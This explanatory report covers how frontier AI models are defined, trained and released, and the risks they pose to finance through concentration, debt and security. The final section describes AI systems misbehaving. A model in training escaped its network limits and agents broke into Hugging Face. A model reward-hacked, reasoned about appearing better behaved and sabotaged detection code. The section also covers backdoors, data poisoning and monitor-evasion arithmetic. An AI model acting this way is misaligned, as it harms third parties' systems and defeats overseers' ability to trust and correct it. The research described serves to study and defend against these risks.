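# Risks of frontier AI models from training through release, and what they mean for finance

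## What a frontier model is and the stages of its life

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program, analyse documents and answer questions, while a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. Most frontier models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A small group of companies builds frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and, a few months behind, DeepSeek in China.

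The dangers of a model change over its life because more people can use it and it becomes harder to stop or alter. Financial institutions face these dangers as users, targets and funders of AI. A bank runs part of its work on a model that another company built and controls. It faces attackers who use models to find and exploit flaws in its software. It also lends to or invests in the companies that train the models, and loses money if they fail.

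### Three ways of drawing the line

The term "frontier" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing ones and adds that some people call the idea hype. The three approaches that matter here define a frontier model by how it compares with other models, how much computation was used to train it, or whether it has a particular ability.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, took the first approach. It reserved the term for highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Read strictly, this includes only the leading models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a later and broader definition, which includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability.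 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now uses a similar twelve-month limit, but in 2023 it still required a model to exceed all existing models, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023).

If the frontier is defined relative to other models, a model can drop off it because competitors improve, even though its weights haven't changed and it keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had. The comparison also can't be made until the model has been trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, which a developer can estimate in advance. Abilities often come to light only after training or even after release, by which time the harm or the theft may have happened.

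The best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model above 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a risk specific to the most advanced models, not in its financial sense. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider may argue that its model falls short of this test despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that is below the threshold.

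The compute threshold has known faults. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the compute used in the first, largest phase of training has become a weaker guide because developers now gain much of a model's ability from later training and from letting it compute for longer on each answer. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while large numbers of other models had probably already crossed the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified 33 models above the threshold, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Because the threshold is fixed,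 it ends up including many models that are no longer considered frontier.

The third approach defines a frontier model by what it can do, regardless of rank or size. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system as a whole, takes this approach in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The paper covers advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". Its two examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to what a bank's supervisor wants to know. But it sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but not break into a network.

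### One model under three definitions

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026, counts as a frontier model depends on the definition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own report, places the model roughly three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. On relative capability, it therefore fails the strict British wording but passes comfortably if a year's lag is allowed.

For compute, there is a common rule of thumb:

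C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights used for each token (a word or piece of a word), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the 6 stands for roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out the correction. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about 3% below the European threshold. Another 3 × 10^23 would put the model over it. The estimate leaves out all later training, and the rule is not accurate to 3%, so whether the presumption applies to V4-Pro could depend on how its training operations are counted.

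The evidence on V4-Pro's ability is mixed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that V4-Pro did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders in hacking. DeepSeek's internal tests on agent tasks had put V4-Pro ahead of Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations and cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. The ESRB lists DeepSeek among the companies able to develop the kind of model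 it worries about, but does not say whether V4-Pro is one.

V4-Pro qualifies as a frontier model by the twelve-month measure and narrowly misses by a rough count of compute, while its status by cyber ability is undecided. It is a frontier model in the ordinary sense of being "at or near the highest capability".

### From pre-training to retirement

A lifecycle stage is a period in a model's life defined by who can use the model and who can still stop or change it. The first stages consist of training runs, each one continuous computation that sets or adjusts the model's weights. In pre-training, the weights start out random. The model predicts the next word of a text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats across trillions of words. Few organisations can afford this. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

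Developers usually begin post-training with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of selected examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this phase to teach a model to follow instructions, to refuse some requests and to work as an agent. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Post-training can also produce abilities that nobody was aiming for. The developers of the models in the ESRB note trained them to write good code, and the models also gained the ability to break code, although hacking was not the main objective of their training.

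Internal use begins when a developer starts using the model for its own work, before or apart from any release to customers. In testing, the developer and sometimes outside bodies such as AISI measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use: refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, and monitoring.

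Developers can release a model in several ways. In a restricted release, only selected organisations get access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, for instance, offered models with strong hacking skills to chosen technology firms, financial institutions and governments so that they could repair their software first. In a general release, anyone may sign up, but the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. An open-weight release lets anyone download, run and alter the weights. Developers sometimes move through these forms in order, which is called staged release, and sometimes go directly to an open-weight release.

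Models keep changing after release. A developer may train the model further, tighten its safeguards or give it new tools, and outsiders may fine-tune an open-weight model for their own purposes. Whether a changed model counts as a new one is partly a legal question. The law firm Orrick explained in *EU Commission* (2025) that under EU rules a developer's own later training never creates a new model, but an outsider who modifies a model using more than a third of the original compute becomes the provider of a new one. A developer retires a model by no longer offering it. If the model is open-weight, this ends only the developer's support, because every copy still runs.

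### Two published lifecycles

Other authors divide a model's life differently. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sets out seven stages. It separates "upstream" risks, which arise from building a model, from "downstream" risks, which arise from using it. Ee and colleagues propose six phases, adapted from schemes software companies use to build security into their products.

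| Point in the model's life | Kangeter | Ee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data collection and preprocessing; model architecture | Plan scope and design architecture; collect and process data |
| Pre-training and post-training | Model training and evaluation | Train and align model |
| Internal use | No stage | No stage |
| Testing | Part of training and evaluation | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
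| Release | Model deployment; model application; user interaction | Staged deployment |
| Later change | Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | Operate and monitor |
| Retirement | No stage | No stage; shutdown is one possible response to an incident |

Kangeter says more about what happens after a model is released, including the separate companies that build applications on it, and so is the better guide to where a bank's software supplier comes in. Ee and colleagues say more about the decision to release. In their scheme, the developer assesses the risks before each significant step and must be willing not to release the model at all, which makes it the better guide to a developer's choices. Both begin a model's life with planning and data. The European Commission begins it later, at the start of the large pre-training run, according to a passage of its guidelines quoted by the news site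 PPC Land.

Real models depart from the sequence in several ways. One is internal use, for which neither scheme has a stage. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other fields, then used them as teachers to train the single model it released. The specialists were therefore in use inside the company while the released model was still in training. DeepSeek also called the release a "preview", though anyone could download the weights. By July 2026, according to the ESRB, Anthropic had suspended access to Claude Mythos for all customers, citing US export controls, so the model went from restricted release to withdrawal without a general release. The timing of testing also varies. Ee and colleagues allow it to overlap with training, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3, another open-weight model, only once the weights were public.

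### Four questions for each stage

Because the order of the stages varies, knowing a model's stage is less useful for judging the danger than knowing what the model can do, who can access it, what safeguards limit their use of it, and whether the developer can undo the step.

The answers to these questions can change independently. Better prompts, tools or supporting software can improve a model's capabilities without changing its weights, as the UK government paper pointed out. Who can use a model depends on price as well as permission. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On safeguards, V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The forms of release differ most in whether the developer can withdraw the model.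 Anthropic could cut off access to Mythos, but DeepSeek cannot recall V4-Pro from the people who have copied it.

### The bank's own lifecycle

A bank that uses a model has its own lifecycle to manage, from adopting the model to dropping it. The closest match in the general schemes is the "Deploy and Use" phase in the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. As Ee and colleagues summarise it, this phase involves running a pilot, checking that the model works with older systems, verifying compliance with regulation and managing the change in the organisation. A bank may do this a year after the developer's general release, with a model that is no longer at the frontier.

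The developer's lifecycle for a model can disrupt the bank's. When a developer changes a model, the bank is no longer running the version it approved. When a developer retires a model, the bank has to replace it on the developer's timetable. Governments can have the same effect. According to the ESRB, for example, Anthropic revoked the access that some EU institutions had gained to its restricted models. With open weights, the bank can keep running the version it tested for as long as it likes, but it has to maintain that version itself.

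A bank may also not notice when it starts using a model, because models come inside suppliers' products as well as through the bank's own purchases. For this reason, the ESRB wants institutions to know where AI is used in their customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and third-party software. Even a bank that has never used a frontier model can be attacked by someone who has one.

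## Why few organisations can train frontier models, and the risks of that concentration

Training runs are concentrated when a few organisations do most of the training that produces frontier models. The suppliers that banks buy from can also be concentrated, and either kind of concentration can exist without the other. For example, ten banks could buy fraud-detection software from ten different firms that all built their products on one developer's model. Conversely, ten banks could rent all their models from one cloud company that offers the work of eight developers.

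### The cost of entry

A developer pays for a training run before it knows whether the model will sell, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people use the result or a hundred million. If F is the fixed cost of making the model, c the cost of serving one unit of use and q the number of units sold, the average cost of a unit is:

F/q + c

The first term shrinks as q grows, so the developer with the most customers can undercut a smaller rival or outspend it on the next model.

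Anthropic's accounts show how strong this effect is. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier, while the cost of running Claude for customers rose only about 2.3 times, to $2.4 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also paying partners' fees and marketing. Tom's Hardware estimates that computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier. Because revenue grew faster than this cost, its share of revenue fell from slightly over 100% to 36%. A rival with the same margins and a tenth of the revenue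 would have had about $1.1 billion to pay for the same programme.

The serving figures probably make Anthropic's margins look better than they are. Customers wanted more computing than the company had, which limited what it spent on serving them. When it runs short, it rents extra capacity at a higher price. Serving an extra user still costs something, though little compared with training. Even with these margins, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

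A newcomer with enough money would still have to find chips and electricity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) notes that a few highly specialised companies dominate much of the production of AI hardware, that the chip industry is concentrated in East Asia, and that a lack of grid connections and labour could hold back data centres. Developers respond by booking capacity years ahead. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion by mid-2026, and the company has since signed roughly $245 billion more, including leases.

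The total value of Anthropic's computing commitments is uncertain. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals in the prospectus to between $782 billion and $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that such sums mix firm and conditional obligations, and that Anthropic redacted its own total. Reuters earlier reported a figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft. About 80% of that amount either cannot be cancelled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

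Some sellers of computing power also compete with their customers. Google supplies Anthropic with its TPU chips and also trains the Gemini models. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic. A developer's ability to train can therefore depend on a company that would gain if that developer fell behind.

### Which figures are public

The best-documented figure is capital spending by the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres. The Bank of England counts five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2025 analysts expected these companies to spend less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 the forecast had risen to more than $1 trillion. Most of what the companies build can serve customers as well as train models, so the forecasts show how fast the industry is growing but not how much training costs.

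Training compute is much harder to establish. DeepSeek published enough about V4-Pro to support the rough estimate given earlier. There are no confirmed figures for the number of operations used to train the closed models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, or for the clusters (groups of linked chips) they were trained on. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's computing as one shared pool, doesn't explain how the company divides it between training, research and customers, and gives no capacity in gigawatts. The company's accounts provide only a loose upper limit on the cost of training compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.6 billion on computing for everything other than serving paying customers, and training accounted for only part of that.

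There is also no agreed number of frontier developers. Epoch AI counts 33 models above the European threshold, but a single developer may have trained several of them. The ESRB names developers without giving a total. It says that most of the leading companies able to build models with strong hacking skills are headquartered in the United States, and that some, such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, are headquartered in China. The only prominent developer based in the EU is Mistral, in France.

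### An index that needs better data

Economists and competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives large firms more weight than their shares alone would. In a hypothetical market where three developers hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. Ten developers with 10% each would give 10 × 100 = 1,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000.

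No one can compute the index reliably for frontier training. The natural measure would be each developer's share of all the compute used for frontier training, but the closed developers do not publish this. Revenue is easier to find, but it measures sales, and a company can train a great deal while selling little, as Anthropic did in early 2025. The result also depends on which companies count as being at the frontier. Suppose a looser definition adds five followers to the invented market, each with 5% of the enlarged total. The three leaders then hold 30%, 22.5% and 22.5%, and the index drops from 3,400 to about 2,040, although no company has changed what it does. The index also treats firms as independent, so it does not capture a developer's reliance on chips rented from a rival.

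### Whether concentration makes the models more dangerous

One argument that this concentration is risky is that a flaw in a widely used model reaches many users at once. This is plausible, because it already happens with other software. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a fault at one security company disrupted organisations around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies alone. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, warned G20 finance ministers that cyber disruption can spread between countries through common technology providers. But the spread of a flaw depends on how many institutions run the same model, and only indirectly on how many organisations could have trained one. Even with twenty frontier developers, the exposure would be just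 as large if most banks chose the same one. Concentration can also speed up repairs. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can fix a fault for every customer in one step, whereas each company running its own copy of an open-weight model has to make the change itself.

The best-supported premise is that one government can cut off access, because this happened in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI first gave their restricted hacking models mainly to American institutions, then to a few other jurisdictions, and later to institutions in some EU member states but not all. Anthropic then withdrew access, citing US export controls. The ESRB compares this with existing limits on advanced chips and rare earth minerals, and thinks governments could permanently class such models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Governments could then use access to put pressure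 on the European financial system. The EU has some leverage because the AI Act applies to any model on its market, wherever the developer is based, but the Act does not oblige developers to sell their models there.

The risk of a government cutting off access to models depends much more on where developers are based than on how many there are. If ten equal developers were all based in one country, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be only 1,000, yet one government could cut off all ten. Three developers in three countries would be far more concentrated by that index, but much harder for any single government to cut off.

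At the frontier, a few companies decide for everyone. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, a decision with consequences well beyond its own customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would otherwise oversee the company. Whether this concentration makes the world less safe is harder to say, because it depends on whether other decision-makers would choose better. The delay itself looks cautious, and it would have achieved less with thirty developers at the frontier, because the least cautious of the others could have gone ahead.

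### Oversight and slowing down

The main argument in favour of concentration is that a few developers are easier to supervise and coordinate than many. A regulator with a small number of specialists can put a team inside three companies but not inside thirty. An agreement to slow down is also more likely to hold among a few developers. Suppose each has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 73% (0.9³) for three developers and 35% (0.9¹⁰) for ten. In practice their choices are not independent, because each has more reason to break the agreement if it expects another to, and this makes an agreement among a large group even more fragile.

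The evidence from 2026 supports the claim about oversight better than the claim about slowing down. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work within the company) whatever its rivals do, but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. The company also says its business depends on using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this. Its contracts add to the pressure, because the high fixed costs that keep the number of frontier developers small also give each one a reason not to pause. If about 80% of a developer's computing bill falls due whether or not it trains anything, a pause saves little money and delays the revenue meant to pay the bill.

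The split between the United States and China is another obstacle, because an agreement among American companies would leave out DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors. Bailey has called for more international cooperation on testing models before and after release, "especially involving China", as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

### Cheaper models

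Both sides of this debate assume that few organisations will be able to train frontier models, but falling costs could undermine that assumption. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with roughly 10^25 operations and says it is only months behind the leading models. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above the European compute threshold to grow several-fold by 2028. Running costs are falling too. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and the Bank of England expects that open-weight models could be cheaper to run than proprietary ones.

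These gains lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but the frontier keeps advancing. Suppose a given level costs $1 billion to train this year and $300 million next year. A new company may then be able to afford it, while the leader spends $3 billion and moves further ahead. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern, since its computing for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. Efficiency therefore weakens the leaders' control of abilities that are a few months or a year old much faster than their control of the newest ones. This gives some protection to a European bank that loses access to an American model, because a slightly weaker substitute exists. It also limits how long a government or developer can keep a dangerous ability in few hands.

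### How the financial system pays for training

Until recently, hyperscalers paid most of the cost of AI infrastructure from their own cash flow, according to the Bank of England's October 2025 article *All chips in!*. The Bank's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cites industry estimates that the cost could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside finance, mostly debt.

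By November 2026, the borrowing had become a main concern in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which have a low expected risk of default. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, borrows more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. Other published totals measure different things. The Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan estimates below come from a record of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, described in ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* (2026).

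| Amount | What it measures | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | AI-related bonds that hyperscalers will issue in 2026 | Bank of England |
| About $450 billion | AI-related debt issued worldwide by early September 2026 | Morgan Stanley |
| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' existing debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Bank of England |
| About $4.1 trillion | AI capital spending that debt could pay for from 2026 to 2030 | JP Morgan |

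The last two amounts are similar by coincidence. One is the total of existing obligations, much of which may never cause a loss, and the other is a forecast of future borrowing.

Off-balance-sheet commitments usually work through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one project. The vehicle borrows money to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it or guarantees part of the debt. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts, so the hyperscaler looks less indebted, although it may have to pay if the project fails. The lenders' risk depends on the exact terms of the lease or guarantee, and outsiders struggle to work out who would bear a loss.

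In circular financing, a technology company invests in an AI company that then buys the technology company's products. If a chip maker puts $10 billion into a developer that spends it all on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker records $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. If customers never come, the chip maker loses its future sales and the value of its stake. A related practice is the backstop, a promise to pay if another company can't. Nvidia has given so many within the AI supply chain that critics speak of a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

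### From a late model to a lender's loss

Anthropic has published enough information to show how a failed or delayed training programme might affect lenders. In a hypothetical case, a new model arrives a year late or is no better than the old one. Customers hold back spending or move to a rival, so revenue stops growing, but computing bills keep rising because Anthropic signed the contracts long before.

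Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the deals would cost about $36 billion a year more than the company took in, before any other expenses. According to thezvi, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, which would cover that gap for more than three and a half years. The real costs would be higher, but payments also build up gradually, so one late model would be unlikely to bankrupt a company with such reserves. A developer with less cash could not cover such a gap for as long.

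The developer would next give up whatever capacity it can. Most of Anthropic's contracts have no easy exit. The large exception is its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. A cancellation moves the loss from the developer to the owner of the chips, who must find another tenant. If the owner has borrowed against the expected rent, its lenders are exposed to a training programme they may never have examined.

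How much lenders lose depends on the collateral. Investors have mostly made loans of more than ten years, secured mainly against data-centre buildings. A building that can't support the latest chips may lose its value well before the loan is due. Chips have short and uncertain lives, although current shortages have kept older ones in demand. If a hyperscaler has guaranteed the debt, it takes the loss and can probably absorb it. Otherwise the loss falls on banks, bondholders or private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the public markets. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

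The trouble can then spread to borrowers with no connection to the delayed model. Lenders charge similar projects more or refuse to lend to them. Falling share prices force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell other assets, possibly including government bonds, and ordinary companies pay more to borrow.

In July the Bank of England tested a much larger shock, in which investors lose faith in AI profits. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay over safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with more expensive credit accounting for about half of the effect and falling shares for about 36%. The Bank judged that UK banks could withstand this because they had passed stress tests at least as severe. But its scenario assumed that government bond markets kept working, and the Bank acknowledged that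 the consequences could be more serious if they did not.

### Markets in autumn 2026

Part of this chain occurred in November 2026, though no training run had failed. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). Investors feared that the Democrats' gains in the US midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, which higher interest rates were already making more expensive. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk, as The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported. AMD's shares fell about 15%, even though it had just announced that its data-centre revenue had more than doubled.

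Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and is much smaller than the hyperscalers, fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default for five years rose to a record. Amazon and Alphabet shares fell only 2% to 3%, which suggests that investors were more concerned about companies that depend on continued borrowing. The next day, South Korea's main share index fell more than 6% and Japan's fell 5.9%, while European technology shares recovered from early losses.

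Share prices stayed volatile. In the week before the Bank of England published its November report, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value, then regained part of it. Over three months the major share indices fell only about 4% to 6%, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified some of the falls by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. Private credit funds were becoming choosier about which data centres to finance.

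The autumn's events are therefore good evidence that doubts about AI can move share prices across continents in a day, and some evidence that such doubts raise borrowing costs for the weaker builders. They provide little evidence about what happens when a large AI borrower defaults. The Bank was confident enough in UK lenders to propose cutting their capital requirements by a further 0.3 percentage points on the same day as it issued its warnings.

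## Risks during training and internal use, before anyone outside has access

A training run can harm people who didn't pay for it and don't use the resulting model. But people often treat release as the start of risk, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, and some developers' rules reflect this view. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models the company has released, but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases".

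Training used to consist mainly of predicting text, which involves no actions. An agent in training now runs programs on real computers, often for hours. A gap in the barriers around those computers can let it reach systems that belong to someone else.

Some harm is immediate, as when an agent enters a real system or a thief copies the weights. Training can also introduce a defect into the weights that causes harm months later, perhaps inside a bank. Disconnecting the training computers from the internet helps prevent the immediate harm, but the defect will still be in the weights when the developer releases the model.

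### Agents that reach real systems

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a fault in the network settings to gain limited internet access and then contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Two months earlier, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

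A model can attack computer systems without anyone asking it to. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds the answer to a hard task somewhere on a network can score as well as one that works it out, and training then reinforces the way it got the answer.

A model in training could probe the systems of a bank that has no dealings with the developer, and the bank's staff would see an intrusion with no obvious link to a training run. It is unclear how often such things happen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That count is so far one side's allegation in a court case.

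### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 1.6 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff far more time to notice.

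*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) focuses on model theft by employees and contractors. Delaney and colleagues reason that an outside hacker would find a model in internal use no easier to steal than one already on sale, and possibly harder. But an unreleased model is a more attractive target if it is much more capable than anything the public can use.

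Unauthorised distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Developers also use distillation legitimately, as DeepSeek did when it used its own specialist models to train V4. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough to resemble ordinary use. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

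A distilled copy is imperfect and tends to be strongest on the subjects the copier asked about. It might also answer requests that the original refuses. Most unauthorised distillation can happen only after release, because before then only staff and testers can collect the model's answers.

### Poisoned data

Developers train models on text from the open internet, which anyone can add to. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in that text to change how the finished model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input.

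In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

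The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

If an attacker needs the same number of documents however large the training text is, those documents make up a smaller share of the text as it grows. In the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the same 250 documents would account for about one token in 79 million. It is unknown whether they would have any effect there, because the experiment stopped at 13 billion weights, far short of a frontier model, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. The result is good evidence that size alone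 does not protect a model, but not that frontier models contain harmful backdoors.

Removing a backdoor can be difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers installed the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment provides little evidence of how likely one is to occur.

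### Rewarded shortcuts and unintended goals

A developer can also introduce a defect accidentally, without any attacker. This can happen through reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass a set of tests can repair the program or write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two, training reinforces both.

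Imperfect detection may not be enough to stop this. In a hypothetical task, success earns one point and the model succeeds honestly 20% of the time. A shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, but the developer detects it with probability d and deducts one point when it does. The average score from the shortcut is:

0.9 − d

This is higher than the honest score of 0.2 unless d exceeds 0.7. If a monitor caught half of all cheating, cheating would still be rewarded more than honest behaviour. The developer can also penalise only the cheating it detects, so penalties can favour cheating that is harder to see.

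The strongest experiment on what reward hacking leads to is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

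Safety training with ordinary chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks. Other remedies worked better, including more varied safety training and closing off the shortcuts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with other misconduct.

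The experiment is more convincing because it used real training tasks rather than artificial ones. But the researchers gave the model information about how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded, so their percentages don't estimate how often released models behave this way.

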